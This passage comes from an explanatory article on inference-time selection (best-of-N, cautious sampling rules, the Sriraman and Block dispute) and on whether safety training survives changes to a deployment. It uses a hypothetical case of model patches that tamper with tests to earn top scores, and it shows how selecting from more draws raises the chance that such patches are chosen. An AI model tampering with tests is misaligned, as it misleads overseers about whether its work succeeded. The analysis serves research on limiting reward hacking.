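π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × max( 0, (score(y) − λ)/β )

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The software draws responses from the model and accepts each at random in proportion to its weight. Nearly equal scores get nearly equal weights, so a slightly overrated response gains only a slight advantage.

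Suppose 89.9% of a model's patches deserve a score of 0.5 and get it, and 10% deserve 0.9 and get it. The remaining 0.1% tamper with the tests and get 1, though they deserve 0.

| Selection | Tampered patch chosen | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% | 0.81 |
| Best-of-32 | 3.2% | 0.86 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 0.33 |
| Cautious rule, β = 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.68 |
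| Cautious rule, β = 0.02 | 1.5% | 0.89 |

The figures for the cautious rule assume enough draws to apply it exactly, so further draws would not change them. With β = 0.02, the rule beats every choice of N. With β = 0.1, it is safer but gives up much of the benefit of selection. Even with β = 0.02, the tampered patch is about 15 times as likely as it is with a single draw, so the rule limits the damage from a flawed selector but does not remove it.

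In Huang and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the cautious rule's accuracy levelled off and sometimes reached a higher peak.

### The dispute over best-of-N

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reject the verdict that best-of-N is suboptimal. They point out that in the experiments of the earlier paper, which Block also worked on, a well-tuned best-of-N mostly gave better answers than the cautious rule or needed fewer draws.

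Their theoretical objection concerns what to measure. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between two responses, so the size of a score has no clear meaning. Doubling every score would quadruple part of what the squared error measures, yet best-of-N would pick the same response. They therefore judge the selector by how often it orders two typical responses wrongly, and they judge the result by its win rate:

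P(selected response is better than a typical one) + ½ × P(the two are equally good)

By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the earlier cautious rule can be arbitrarily worse than the later paper's own alternative. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions. They also agree when answers are simply right or wrong, because win rate and expected reward are then equivalent and tuned best-of-N is optimal under both.

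They also agree that a large N leads to reward hacking. Sriraman and Block's remedy penalises only the probability that a response gains beyond M times its original probability. If the penalty is strong enough to act as a firm limit, a patch with an original probability of 0.1% can't exceed 3.2% at M = 32, however many draws the software takes.

Win rate doesn't measure how serious misconduct is. A slightly clumsy patch and a patch that exposes every customer's password each count as one loss, so a system that wins 99% of comparisons and causes a disaster in the other 1% has an excellent win rate. Expected reward can account for the size of the harm if the reward includes it. The proof that tuned best-of-N is optimal therefore gives little assurance about rare, serious harm.

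Tuning is also the hard part in practice. The two cautious rules need a sample with true scores to set β or M, so they have the same weakness as HedgeTune when misconduct is rare. If the sample contains no misconduct, the setting will not be cautious enough.

### When users change the deployment

Each method depends on something that can change after training:

| Method | What developers need in advance | What a change can undo |
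|---|---|---|
| DAgger with mixed turns | The scaffold, and a teacher that behaves well in the student's situations | New tools or memory lead to situations without labels |
| Correcting single steps | A way to detect violations and a reliable critic | New kinds of hazard have no corrections |
| Changing scaffold and model together | Control of the scaffold, and rewards for both safety and usefulness | Deleting the written skills may remove much of the safety |
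| Training for N draws | N and the quality of the selector | Fewer draws or a weaker selector let more bad outputs through |
| Cautious selection | How reliable the scores are | A new model makes the old setting unreliable |

There is little direct evidence on whether the benefits of these methods carry over when the scaffold or environment changes. Li and colleagues trained and tested in the same scaffold, so their results can't show whether the benefit would carry over to another. Lee and colleagues also applied their method in a second simulator, with different actions and categories of hazard. The model's accuracy at handling hazards rose from 27.4% to 43.8%, mostly in categories for which the method could produce training pairs. Accuracy on food spoilage stayed at 7.9%.

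A company that runs its own product can combine these methods, fix the number of draws and repeat its tests whenever the scaffold changes. A company that releases a model's weights can't do this, because other people will choose the tools, the prompts, the selector and the number of draws. It can still vary the scaffold during training, which should give the model practice in a wider range of situations. It should also keep misconduct rare in single draws, because users can add a selector later but may run the model without one.
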